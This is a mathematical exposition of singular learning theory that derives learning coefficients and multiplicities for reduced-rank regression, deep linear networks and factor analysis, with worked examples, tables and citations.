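A is an H × M matrix of input weights and B is an N × H matrix of output weights. The noise has independent standard normal entries. The H(M + N) weights affect the predictions only through the product BA, whose rank is at most H. Let C₀ be the true matrix and r its rank. K is half the mean squared length of (BA − C₀)x. If no input is a linear combination of the others, K is comparable to

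‖BA − C₀‖²,

the sum of the squared entries, so λ and m do not depend on how the inputs are distributed. They depend on C₀ only through r. Multiplying B on the left and A on the right by invertible matrices turns C₀ into any other matrix of the same rank, and turns K into a comparable function.

The zero set consists of all pairs (A, B) with BA = C₀. For every invertible H × H matrix G, the pair (GA, BG⁻¹) has the same product as (A, B), so each solution belongs to a family of up to H² dimensions. Subtracting H² from the number of weights and halving the result gives the correct λ when r = H. When r < H, many of the matrices G leave some solutions unchanged, and *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that the subtraction is then wrong. The weights that the symmetry does not account for enter K at higher than second order.

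### The formulas for λ and m

The theorem of Aoyagi and Watanabe has five cases:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + H + N + r even | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + H + N + r odd | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 + 1/8 | 2 |

Ordinary regression with MN free coefficients has learning coefficient MN/2, and no case in the table exceeds this value. The conditions are easier to read in terms of M − r, H − r and N − r, the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs beyond those that the true map needs. In each of the upper three rows, one of these numbers is larger than the sum of the other two. In the lower two rows, none is, and the sum of all three has the same parity as M + H + N + r.

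### Removing the regular part

The proof begins by separating the part of the model that behaves like a regular one. Choose bases in which C₀ has an invertible r × r block Σ in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, and divide C = BA into blocks in the same way. Near C₀ the block C₁₁ stays invertible, and one can replace C₂₂ by

R = C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹C₁₂,

which linear algebra calls the Schur complement. The rank of C is r plus the rank of R, so R measures how far C departs from rank r. The blocks C₁₁, C₁₂, C₂₁ and R together are smooth coordinates for C, and K is comparable to

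‖C₁₁ − Σ‖² + ‖C₁₂‖² + ‖C₂₁‖² + ‖R‖².

Varadarajan and colleagues work this out for M = N. The first three blocks have r² + r(M − r) + r(N − r) = r(M + N − r) entries, and A and B can vary all of them independently. Each adds 1/2 to λ. R is itself a product B′A′ of two smaller matrices, one of size (N − r) × (H − r) and the other of size (H − r) × (M − r). The remaining r(2H − r) coordinates have no effect on K. By Lin's rule for sums,

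λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ′ and m = m′,

where λ′ and m′ belong to ‖B′A′‖² near A′ = B′ = 0. This is the same problem with a true map of rank zero.

### Blowing up the rank-zero problem

Write M′ = M − r, H′ = H − r and N′ = N − r. Blow up the subspace B′ = 0: call one entry of B′ t, and write every other entry as t times a new coordinate. The rescaled matrix has an entry equal to 1. Row and column operations can use this entry to clear its row and its column, which leaves a matrix B″ of size (N′ − 1) × (H′ − 1). The matching change of basis in A′ separates one row a₁, with M′ entries, from a smaller matrix A″. Then K is comparable to

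t² (‖a₁‖² + ‖B″A″‖²).

The Jacobian is t to the power N′H′ − 1, so t contributes the ratio N′H′/2.

Now blow up the subspace where a₁ and B″ are both zero. It takes M′ + (N′ − 1)(H′ − 1) equations to define this subspace, and half that number is the next ratio. If an entry of a₁ is the one set to 1, K is a monomial times a non-vanishing function and the work is done. If it is an entry of B″, the bracket has the same form as before with a smaller matrix, and the step repeats. After k repetitions the new ratio is c_k/2, where

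c_k = (N′ − k)(H′ − k) + kM′,

and k runs from 0 to the smaller of N′ and H′. The process must stop, because the matrix loses a row and a column each time. Other polynomials are less obliging. According to *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023), a simple rule that always blows up the variables of lowest degree can run forever.

λ′ is half the smallest c_k, and m′ is the number of values of k that attain it, since all the new coordinates occur together in one patch. As a function of k, c_k is a parabola with its lowest point at k = (N′ + H′ − M′)/2. If M′ + H′ + N′ is even, this is a whole number and the minimum is unique. If the sum is odd, the lowest point falls halfway between two whole numbers, which tie, so m = 2. If the lowest point lies outside the permitted range of k, the minimum is at an end of the range. This produces the three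 cases in which one of M′, H′ and N′ exceeds the sum of the others.

Geometrically, c_k is the codimension of the set of pairs with B′A′ = 0 in which B′ has rank k, meaning the number of dimensions by which that set falls short of the whole space. Requiring rank k removes (N′ − k)(H′ − k) dimensions from the choice of B′, and each of the M′ columns of A′ must then satisfy k equations. In this model, λ is therefore half the codimension of the largest piece of the zero set, and m is the number of pieces that tie for largest. No point of the zero set has a lower λ than the smooth points of its largest piece. The cusp, by contrast, has a zero set of codimension 1, but λ at its tip is 5/12, which is below 1/2.

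### Different functions with the same λ

With two inputs and two outputs, the formulas give these values of (λ, m):

| Hidden units | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (3/2, 1) | not possible |
| 2 | (3/2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 or more | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

For two hidden units, true ranks 1 and 2 both have λ = 2, and only m distinguishes them. The reduction above shows why. At rank 2, K is comparable to a sum of four squares. At rank 1, it is comparable to

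u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + (b′a′)²,

where b′ and a′ are single numbers. The fourth square has become the crossing of the previous section, which has the same λ as a line but a multiplicity of 2. The same happens whenever M = N = H = n: the ranks n − 1 and n both have λ = n²/2, with m = 2 and m = 1.

When the true map has rank 1, one hidden dimension is free, and the network can switch it off by setting either its input weight or its output weight to zero. We can interpret the extra unit of m as the result of having these two options. Either one adds as much to λ as using the dimension would, so λ is the same whether or not the dimension is free. The extra unit of m lowers the free energy by log log n.

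Whether λ and m distinguish functions of different rank depends on the number of hidden units. With three, m separates the zero map from the other functions but no longer separates rank 1 from rank 2. With four or more, the pair (λ, m) is the same for all functions, because the hidden layer is wide enough that the largest piece of the zero set contains output matrices of full rank. Near such a matrix, small changes in A can produce any small change in the function, as in an ordinary regression with four coefficients.

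### Choosing the rank from data

A statistician who fits this model usually has to choose the rank. The Bayesian information criterion penalises each candidate by half its dimension times log n. For matrices of rank at most i, the dimension is i(M + N − i). Half of this is the correct λ when the true rank is exactly i, but it is usually too large when the true rank is lower. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, list the learning coefficients for N = 5 outputs and M = 3 inputs:

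| Model rank | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | | |
| 1 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 9/2 (m = 2) | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

All other entries have m = 1. The ordinary criterion uses the last entry of each row whatever the true rank is. If the true map is zero, its penalty for the rank-3 model is 7.5 log n, although the correct penalty is 4.5 log n − log log n. Drton and Plummer say this is why the ordinary criterion tends to choose ranks that are too small.

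The correct charge depends on the true rank, which is the unknown. Estimating the true rank first and looking up λ does not help, because λ jumps when the rank changes. Their solution, the singular Bayesian information criterion or sBIC, averages over the possibilities. For a model of rank i and a possible true rank j ≤ i, let P_i be the maximum likelihood in model i and define

L_ij = P_i · (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij).

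This approximates the marginal likelihood of model i if the true rank is j. The score L_i of model i is a weighted average of these values, in which the weight of each j is the score of model j itself:

L_i = (Σ L_ij L_j) / (Σ L_j), with both sums over j ≤ i.

L_i appears on both sides, but one can solve the equations in order, starting from the smallest model. Each is quadratic with exactly one positive root. sBIC is log L_i, and one chooses the rank that maximizes it.

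Drton and Plummer prove that the probability of sBIC choosing the smallest correct model tends to 1, and that for a typical true matrix sBIC differs from the logarithm of the marginal likelihood only by a bounded term. They assume, among other things, that the complexity of a given model, n^λ/(log n)^(m−1), is strictly lower when the true rank is lower. In the model with M = N = H = 2, λ is 2 for both rank 1 and rank 2, so the assumption holds for these ranks only because m differs.

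They tested sBIC on simulated data with 10 outputs, 15 inputs and a true matrix of rank 5, whose non-zero singular values were 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They ran 200 simulations at each sample size. At n = 300, sBIC found rank 5 in the vast majority of simulations, while ordinary BIC chose 3 or 4 in almost all of them. At n = 1,000, both almost always chose the correct rank.

A rough calculation explains these results. Fitting one more singular value σ raises the log-likelihood by about nσ²/2, apart from the noise that the larger model also fits. At n = 300 this gain is 24 for the fifth singular value and 54 for the fourth. The ordinary criterion's penalty for going from rank 4 to rank 5 is 8 log n ≈ 46, so the fifth is left out. Its penalty for going from rank 3 to rank 4 is 9 log n ≈ 51, which is so close to the gain that neither rank is clearly favored. The sBIC penalty for the fifth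 is only about 3 log n ≈ 17, because λ for a rank-5 model is 45 if the true rank is 4, compared with 42 for the rank-4 model. At n = 1,000 the gain from the fifth singular value is 80, which exceeds both criteria's penalties for it.

The improvement comes from λ, since the multiplicity m is 1 for every candidate model in this simulation that contains the true matrix. In the table for five outputs and three inputs, only one of the ten entries has m = 2, which changes the score by log log n ≈ 1.7 at n = 300. The multiplicity is needed to make the criterion agree with the marginal likelihood, but it will seldom change which rank the criterion selects.

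### One function, several solutions

All these comparisons were between different true functions. Now take a single function, the zero map, with M = N = H = 2, and compare its solutions. They are the pairs of 2 × 2 matrices with BA = 0, and their type depends on the ranks of A and B. The label (1, 0) will mean that A has rank 1 and B has rank 0. Examples of three types, with the rows of each matrix in order, are:

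- (0, 0): A and B are both zero.
- (1, 0): A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B is zero.
- (1, 1): A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

The set of solutions in the eight-dimensional weight space has three components. Two have four dimensions each, one with B = 0 and A arbitrary, the other with A = 0 and B arbitrary. On the third, both matrices have rank at most 1 and BA = 0. This component has five dimensions, three for a rank-1 matrix B and two for A, because both columns of A must lie on the line that B maps to zero.

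**At (0, 0)** the blow-ups above apply directly. In the patch where all of them are used, K is comparable to t²u²v², and the Jacobian is t³u²v³. The ratios are 2, 3/2 and 2, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

**At (1, 0)** the matrix A has a non-zero entry, so row and column operations bring every nearby A to diagonal form with entries 1 and α. The number α is zero at the point itself. If b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B in the new basis, K is comparable to

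‖b₁‖² + α²‖b₂‖².

The two squares in ‖b₁‖² contribute 1 to λ. In the product, α² has learning coefficient 1/2 and ‖b₂‖² has learning coefficient 1, so the product contributes the smaller value, 1/2, with multiplicity 1. The total is again λ = 3/2 with m = 1.

**At (1, 1)** the same coordinates apply, but b₂ is nonzero. K is therefore comparable to ‖b₁‖² + α², a sum of three squares, so again λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

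The other invariants differ:

| Ranks of A and B | λ | m | Hessian rank | Order of K | Components of the tangent cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3/2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 3/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3/2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At (0, 0), the zero set is its own tangent cone, because multiplying both matrices by a number keeps their product at zero. All three components pass through this point, and only the five-dimensional one is curved. At (1, 0), A is not zero, so the component A = 0 is absent. The equations b₁ = 0 and α = 0 describe the five-dimensional component, and b₁ = b₂ = 0 describes the four-dimensional one. The tangent cone consists of two linear spaces with these dimensions. At (1, 1), only the five-dimensional component is present, and it is smooth there, so the tangent cone is its tangent space.

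The last row of the table shows that solutions that compute the same function can have different λ. Near a solution where A is invertible and B is zero, K is comparable to ‖B‖², a sum of four squares. This matters for attention, the part of a transformer network that selects which inputs to combine. The scores of an attention head depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Varadarajan and colleagues freeze the rest of such a network and train these two matrices to reproduce the attention of a teacher network. If every change in the product changes the attention probabilities, the loss is comparable to that of reduced-rank regression, and the formulas above give λ and m. They prove this at solutions whose unused columns are zero in both matrices, but leave open the case where those columns are non-zero and cancel. The zero map shows that λ can be higher at other solutions with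 the same product.

### The rank of the Hessian as an invariant

The simplifications that preserve λ and m also preserve the Hessian rank. A smooth change of coordinates can alter the eigenvalues of the Hessian at a point of the zero set, but not how many of them are non-zero. Replacing K by a comparable function also preserves this number, because both functions grow quadratically in the same directions.

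The rank also restricts λ. Write ρ for the rank and d for the number of parameters. Each direction of quadratic growth contributes exactly 1/2. In the other d − ρ directions K vanishes to order four or higher, after a suitable change of coordinates, so together they contribute at most (d − ρ)/4. Therefore

ρ/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + ρ)/4.

Graziani uses the upper bound to show that λ drops at a cusp. For the zero map with d = 8, the lower and upper bounds on λ are 0 and 2 at (0, 0), 1 and 5/2 at (1, 0), and 3/2 and 11/4 at (1, 1). All three intervals contain 3/2, so points with three different ranks can have the same λ.

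In this model the rank counts something definite. A small change in the weights changes the function by B·dA + dB·A to first order, and ρ is the number of independent maps of this form. For the zero map with any numbers of inputs and outputs,

ρ = MN − (M − rank A)(N − rank B).

At (0, 0), the network cannot reach any map at first order. At (1, 0), it can reach the maps that use only the input feature A already passes on, which here is the first input. At (1, 1), it can reach all maps except those that carry the input A drops to the output B leaves at zero.

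Because λ and m are equal at the three points, the relative posterior mass near them does not change with n, but it depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In a ball of small radius δ, the volume where K ≤ ε is proportional to ε^(3/2) at all three points, with a coefficient proportional to δ² at (0, 0), δ⁴ at (1, 0) and δ⁵ at (1, 1). The exponent at (0, 0) follows from scaling, since K has degree four in eight weights and 8 − 4 · 3/2 = 2. At (1, 1) the region is a thin layer around a five-dimensional surface. Reducing the radius from 1 to 0.1 therefore increases the mass near (0, 0) relative to (1, 1) by a factor of roughly a thousand, so which solution appears to have the most posterior mass depends largely on the radius chosen.

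### Kurumadani's shortcut

The calculation at (1, 1) needed no blow-up. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula for many points of this kind, where the zero set is smooth. Let c be the codimension of the zero set near the point and ρ the Hessian rank. In the remaining c − ρ directions that leave the zero set, suppose that the log-likelihood ratio first changes at order q, so that K grows like the power 2q. Then m = 1 and

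λ = ρ/2 + (c − ρ)/(2q).

Each direction of quadratic growth contributes 1/2, and each slower direction contributes 1/(2q). The formula holds only if the terms of order q are nonzero in every slower direction and no change in the ρ quadratic directions can cancel them.

Kurumadani's leading example has ρ < c. The model is a mixture of two coins, each tossed twice, and the true distribution is that of a single fair coin. Near equal mixing weights, in suitable coordinates, the leading terms of K are θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, and the mixing weight has no effect when θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero. Then c = 2, ρ = 1 and q = 2, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Kurumadani also checks the formula on reduced-rank regression with one input, two hidden units, two outputs and true rank 1. There c = ρ = 2 at every solution, and λ = 1 agrees with Aoyagi and Watanabe. For the zero map with M = N = H = 2, the formula gives 3/2 at (1,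 1), where c = ρ = 3, and 2 at (2, 0), where c = ρ = 4.

The global λ is the smallest local λ, so the local λ at any smooth point of the zero set gives an upper bound. In reduced-rank regression the best of these bounds is exact, because λ is half the codimension of the largest piece of the zero set. The best bound is too high for the cusp, where λ is lower at the tip. Checking only smooth points also misses any multiplicity above 1. In the model with M = N = H = 2 and true rank 1, every smooth solution has λ = 2 and m = 1, while the solutions with m = 2 lie where two pieces of equal codimension meet.

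### Three ways to compute zero

The solutions (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all produce zero, but in different ways. At (0, 0), the hidden units are always zero, and so are all the output weights. At (1, 0), the first hidden unit equals the first input, but all the output weights are zero. At (1, 1), the first hidden unit again equals the first input, but the only nonzero output weight is on the second hidden unit, which is always zero.

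Probing the hidden layer for the first input would find it at (1, 0) and (1, 1) but not at (0, 0). Setting the second hidden unit to 1 by hand would change the output only at (1, 1). By these tests, the three networks have different mechanisms. They also respond differently to further training. If the target changes from zero to some other map C, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero whatever C is. At (1, 0), only B receives a gradient, and only for the part of C that depends on the first input. At (1, 1), both matrices can receive one.

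They seem better described as one trivial algorithm with different unused parts than as different algorithms, because nothing that differs between them contributes to the output. Shrinking B to zero leads from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and then shrinking A to zero leads to (0, 0). The output stays at zero and λ stays at 3/2 throughout. Unlike λ and m, the Hessian rank and the tangent cone depend on the unused parts, which matter for what the network can learn next.

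Invariants of the germ of K cannot distinguish every pair of mechanisms in this model. At (0, 1), A is zero and B has rank 1, so an output weight reads a hidden unit that is always zero. The mechanism at (1, 0) is the reverse, with a hidden unit carrying an input that no output reads. Replacing A by the transpose of B, and B by the transpose of A, exchanges the two points and leaves ‖BA‖² unchanged. Correlated inputs do not break this symmetry, since a linear change of coordinates in A absorbs the correlations. The germs of K at the two points are therefore the same up to a change of coordinates, and every invariant of the germ has the same value at both, including the full data of a resolution. In the network that computes ba²x², λ was 1/4 for a dead input weight and 1/2 for a dead output weight, because that network squares its input weight but not its output weight.

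## Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with nothing between them:

y = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁x + noise.

Reduced-rank regression is the case L = 2. Adding layers gives the network no new functions, because the layers multiply to give a single matrix whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer (*On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, 2026). Depth changes only the set of weights that produce each function, so any effect of depth on λ or m comes from the parametrisation.

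### A chain of single weights

Suppose that every layer has one unit and that the true function is zero. Then K is a constant times

w₁² w₂² ⋯ w_L².

Each factor has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the product rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = L at the origin. At a point where only j of the weights are zero, the other factors are positive and do not affect λ or m, so λ = 1/2 and m = j. The learning coefficient is therefore the same for every depth and every number of zero weights.

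For this model the volume has an exact formula. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and we drop the constant in front of K,

V(ε) = √ε · Σ (½ log 1/ε)^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to L − 1.

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the region where K ≤ ε takes up 0.1 per cent of the parameter space for one weight, 3 per cent for three weights, 18 per cent for five and 84 per cent for ten, although λ = 1/2 in every case. For ten weights, the term that m describes, which has the highest power of the logarithm, contributes only 10 of the 84 percentage points. It dominates the sum only when log(1/ε) is much larger than the number of layers.

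If three weights in a chain are zero, the output stays zero unless all three change. In this model, m measures this redundancy but does not identify which layers have the zero weights, since any three give m = 3.

### Aoyagi's formula

In 2024 Aoyagi found λ and m for every choice of widths, depth and true map. Write d₀, d₁, …, d_L for the widths, from the input to the output, and r for the rank of the true map. The calculation has three steps:

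1. Subtract r from every width and sort the results from smallest to largest.
2. Starting from the smallest, take as many of these reduced widths as possible. If ℓ + 1 of them are taken, their sum S must be at least ℓ times the largest one taken.
3. Let a be the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, and let Q be the sum of the squares of the reduced widths taken.

Then

λ = r(d₀ + d_L − r)/2 + (S² + a(ℓ − a))/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

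m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The term containing r is the regular part, as in reduced-rank regression. The multiplicity m exceeds 1 exactly when ℓ does not divide S. If the true map has the highest rank that the narrowest layer allows, one reduced width is zero, only the regular part of λ remains, and m = 1. Adding biases to every layer increases λ by d_L/2 and leaves m unchanged, because the output bias can absorb the effect of all the other biases.

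Step 2 excludes layers that are much wider than the rest. For the zero map with layer widths 2, 3, 2, 3, the widths sum to 10, which is at least 3 × 3, so all four layers are included. If the output layer has width 4 instead, the sum is 11, which is less than 3 × 4, so the output layer is excluded. λ is 2 in both cases, but m falls from 3 to 2.

Depth has a limited effect on λ in wider networks too. Let all the widths be d and the true map be zero. For d = 10, λ is 50 with one layer of weights, 37.5 with two, 30 with five, and 27.5 with ten or more. In general, λ falls to d(d+1)/4 at depth d and stays there, while m = d(L − d) + 1 grows by d with each further layer.

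With d = 10, thirty layers give m = 201. At n = 10⁶, the term (m − 1) log log n is then about 525, while λ log n is only about 380. The integral of exp(−nK) against the prior cannot exceed 1, so its negative logarithm cannot be negative, and the remaining terms of the expansion must contribute at least 145. Including m in the free energy formula without those terms would give about −145, which is impossible. Leaving m out is no safer, because the formula then omits the extra volume that depth creates.

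### Three reasons for a product to vanish

The network with widths 2, 3, 2, 3 is small enough to examine completely. A₁ is a 3 × 2 matrix, A₂ is 2 × 3 and A₃ is 3 × 2. For the zero map, S = 10, ℓ = 3, a = 1 and Q = 26, so

λ = (100 + 2)/12 − 26/4 = 2 and m = 1 · 2 + 1 = 3.

For true maps of rank 1 and 2, λ is 5/2 and 3, with m = 1 in both cases.

Koncki and Rimányi (2025), in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, use the same widths as an example. They call the components of largest dimension the "main reasons" for the product to be zero. Here there are three, and each has codimension 4:

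- A₁ has rank 1, and A₂ sends its image to zero.
- A₂ has rank 1, and the image of A₁ lies in its kernel, the set of vectors that it sends to zero.
- A₃ has rank 1, and the image of A₂A₁ is the line that A₃ sends to zero.

These conditions describe typical points of each component. There is also a fourth component, where A₃ = 0 and the other matrices are arbitrary, but it has codimension 6.

As in the previous section, row and column operations bring K to a simple form near each kind of solution. Each letter in the table stands for a coordinate that is zero at the solution.

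| Ranks of A₁, A₂, A₃ | K is comparable to | λ | m | Hessian rank | Components through the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | s² + t² + u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | s² + t² + u² + a²b² | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, with A₂A₁ = 0 and A₃A₂ ≠ 0 | s² + t² + (g² + h²)(u² + a²b²) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | ‖A₃A₂A₁‖² | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 0, with A₂A₁ invertible | ‖A₃‖² | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

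In the third row, g² + h² has learning coefficient 1 and multiplicity 1, and u² + a²b² has learning coefficient 1 and multiplicity 2. Because the coefficients are equal, the product rule adds the multiplicities, so the product has learning coefficient 1 and multiplicity 3. Adding the squares s² and t² raises λ to 2.

In the rows with λ = 2, m is the number of main reasons that apply at once. This generalizes the scalar chain, where each zero weight is a sufficient reason for the output to be zero. But m can differ from the number of matrices that have lost rank. If A₁ and A₃ both have rank 1, but A₂ maps the image of A₁ to a nonzero subspace that A₃ then maps to zero, only the last main reason applies and m = 1.

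### Components as patterns of strands

In *Geometry of the fibers of the multiplication map*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) explain where these components and their dimensions come from. The multiplication map sends the matrices A₁, …, A_L to their product, and its fibre over the true map is the zero set of K. They first study the fibre over the zero map. A true map of higher rank reduces to this case the same way as in reduced-rank regression.

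Changing the basis in every layer, including the input and output, turns any solution for the zero map into another one. By a theorem of Pierre Gabriel, every solution looks like a set of strands in suitable bases. Each strand starts in one layer, ends in the same or a later layer, and passes unchanged through any layers between. The number of strands with each pair of start and end layers determines the solution up to a change of basis, and so do the ranks of all the partial products A_j ⋯ A_(i+1). A given network has only finitely many solutions up to a change of basis. The product is zero exactly when no strand runs from input to output.

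Solutions of type P are limits of solutions of type Q exactly when no partial product has a higher rank in P than in Q. The components of the fibre are therefore the closures of the types whose ranks cannot be raised without making the full product non-zero.

The codimension of a type is the number of pairs of strands in which one strand begins and ends later than the other, and begins no later than the layer just after the other ends. For each such pair, an independent small change to the weights joins the two strands and so changes the type. In a typical solution where A₁ has rank 1 and A₂ maps the image of A₁ to zero, one input strand ends at the input layer and another ends in the first hidden layer. Two new strands begin in the first hidden layer and run to the output. Either of the two strands that end early can be joined to either of the two that reach the output, which gives 2 × 2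 = 4 pairs, matching the codimension found above.

If the widths never decrease from input to output, the components have an even simpler description. Every input strand has one cut, and there are no other cuts. Let e_i be the number of strands cut by the matrix A_i, so that the e_i add up to d₀. The codimension is then

Σ e_i(d_i − d₀) + Σ e_i e_j,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with j ≤ i, including j = i. The smallest value over all choices of the e_i is the codimension C of the fibre, and the number of choices that attain it is the number of components of largest dimension.

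This expression also explains how depth and width enter Aoyagi's formula. Cutting a strand at a wide layer adds more to the codimension, because the strand could reconnect in more ways, so the widest layers receive no cuts. When all widths are d, the codimension is (d² + Σ e_i²)/2, which is smallest when the cuts are spread evenly. With d or more layers, each strand can be cut in a different layer, which gives a codimension of d(d+1)/2. Further layers add more ways to place the cuts but cannot reduce the codimension.

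If the widths are in another order, one can sort them first, because Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi used topology to prove that neither C nor the number of largest components depends on the order. They found this surprising and know of no elementary proof. Sorting does change the components, so Koncki and Rimányi needed a separate construction to describe the largest ones in the original order.

As with two layers, λ is half the codimension of the fibre over the true map. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi obtain this by comparing their formula for the codimension with Aoyagi's formula for λ, so we still need Aoyagi's calculation to show that no singular point has a lower λ than the smooth points. They also expect the local λ at each solution to be half the codimension of the largest component through it. The five solutions in the table agree with this, but there is no general proof yet.

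### Fibres with the same λ and m

The largest components of the fibre have codimension 2λ. Together, λ and m do not determine most other features of the fibre.

Networks with the same λ and m can have fibres with different total numbers of components. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi compare the widths 2, 3, 2 with 2, 2, 3. For the zero map, both networks have λ = 2 and m = 2, and both fibres have two components of codimension 4. The fibre for 2, 2, 3 has a third component, of codimension 6, where the second matrix is zero. The largest components have dimension 8 in the first fibre and 6 in the second, because the networks have 12 and 10 weights respectively.

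Even the number of largest components is not fixed. Consider the zero map in two networks:

| Widths | λ | m | Components of codimension 3 | Components of codimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3/2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3/2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

In the network with one input, the signal after each layer is a single vector of three numbers, and any of the five matrices can map it to zero. In the network with two inputs, the signal has two independent components, and any of the four matrices can map one or both to zero. There are six ways to eliminate the components in different layers and four ways to eliminate both in the same layer.

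Here m is 5 although six components of largest dimension meet at the origin, so the rule from the smaller examples no longer holds. In terms of ℓ and a, the number of largest components is the binomial coefficient "ℓ choose a", and m is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The two agree whenever ℓ is at most 3 and first differ at ℓ = 4 and a = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relationship between them. (Their statement of the formula for m omits the final 1, but the scalar chain shows that it is needed.)

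λ and m also don't determine how the components meet. In the network with widths 2, 3, 2, 3, the solution where all three matrices have rank 1 has the same λ and m as the solution where all three are zero. But three components pass through the rank-1 solution, where the Hessian has rank 2, and four pass through the zero solution, where the Hessian has rank 0. The multiplicity depends only on the components that meet at a parameter and tie for the lowest λ.

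### Changes of basis

Nearly all of these distinctions concern maps of lower rank than the narrowest layer allows. If the true map has the maximum rank, the fibre is smooth. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) shows that small changes to the weights can then produce, to first order, every small rank-preserving change in the map. In suitable coordinates, K is therefore the same function near every solution, so every invariant of its germ has the same value at all of them.

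For example, a network with one input, three hidden units and one output can compute y = x with input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weights of either (1, 0, 0) or (1, 7, 0). The weight 7 multiplies a hidden unit that is always zero. For the zero map of the previous section, such an unused output weight could change the Hessian rank. Here K is comparable to the square of a single coordinate near both solutions, so the Hessian has rank 1 at both.

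Much of the fibre consists of one network written in different bases. If there are L square layers of width d and the true map is invertible, the fibre has dimension (L − 1)d², the same as that of the group of basis changes in the L − 1 hidden layers. In this case, any two solutions differ only by a change of basis. With ten layers, nine tenths of the directions in parameter space only change the basis, and moving along them arguably does not change the algorithm.

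A non-linearity removes most of this freedom. ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, do not allow an arbitrary change of basis between layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that some neurons can still have the freedom of a matrix factorisation. The second hidden layer receives only non-negative values, so some of its neurons may act linearly on all their inputs. Together, these neurons must produce a particular linear map, and their incoming and outgoing weights form a continuous family of factorisations of it. The other neurons each have a breakpoint within the range of inputs. Apart from reordering and rescaling, the only freedom in these neurons is the choice of which side of the breakpoint each is active on. The results on products of matrices can therefore apply to one part of a ReLU network without describing the rest.

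To analyze ReLU networks, Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions in which the same units are active. The network is linear in each region. A unit that stays off for all inputs, even when the weights change slightly, can be removed before the calculation. But the weights must fit the true function in all regions at once. Because the regions share weights, Lin's rule for sums does not apply, so one cannot find λ by adding the coefficients of the separate linear networks.

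## Factor analysis, item response models and hyperplane arrangements

For linear networks, the first step in finding λ and m was to replace K with a sum of squared polynomials, where the polynomials are the entries of BA − C₀. Statisticians have used the same approach for models without layers, and some of these models now have exact formulas too.

### From K to an ideal

Suppose that, near a true parameter, K is comparable to f₁² + … + f_r², where the f_i are the functions that must vanish for the model to be right. The ideal they generate is the set of all sums h₁f₁ + … + h_rf_r with analytic coefficients h_i. Lin proves that λ and m depend only on this ideal. If g₁, …, g_s generate the same ideal, each g_j is a sum of the f_i with coefficients that stay bounded near the true parameter, so the sum of the g_j² is at most a constant times the sum of the f_i². The same holds in reverse, so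 the two sums are comparable.

This allows algebra that would be awkward on K itself. Take the three conditions xy − 1 = 0, xz = 0 and yz = 0. Since

z = y·(xz) − z·(xy − 1),

z belongs to the ideal, and the second and third conditions are multiples of z. The ideal therefore needs only the generators xy − 1 and z. Near any solution these are two independent coordinates, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

The aim is to find monomial generators, if necessary after blow-ups whose Jacobians enter the count. For monomials, λ and m follow from the Newton polyhedron, which generalizes the Newton polygon to any number of parameters. If the diagonal enters the polyhedron at (t, …, t), then λ = 1/(2t), and m is the codimension of the smallest face that contains this point. The factor 2 appears because K contains the squares of the generators. For other ideals, as with the polygon, 1/(2t) is only an upper bound on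 λ.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among p observed variables by a smaller number k of unobserved ones, called factors. The model is

X = AF + noise,

where F contains k independent standard normal factors, A is a p × k matrix of loadings, and the noise in variable i has its own variance ψ_i. X is then normal with covariance matrix AAᵀ + diag(ψ). Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, calculate λ and m for this model.

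Near the true covariance matrix Σ₀, with entries σ_ij, K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the entries. The diagonal conditions are |a_i|² + ψ_i = σ_ii, where a_i is row i of A. Each contains a noise variance ψ_i that appears in no other condition, so together they contribute p/2 to λ. The remaining conditions, a_i · a_j = σ_ij for i ≠ j, involve only the loadings.

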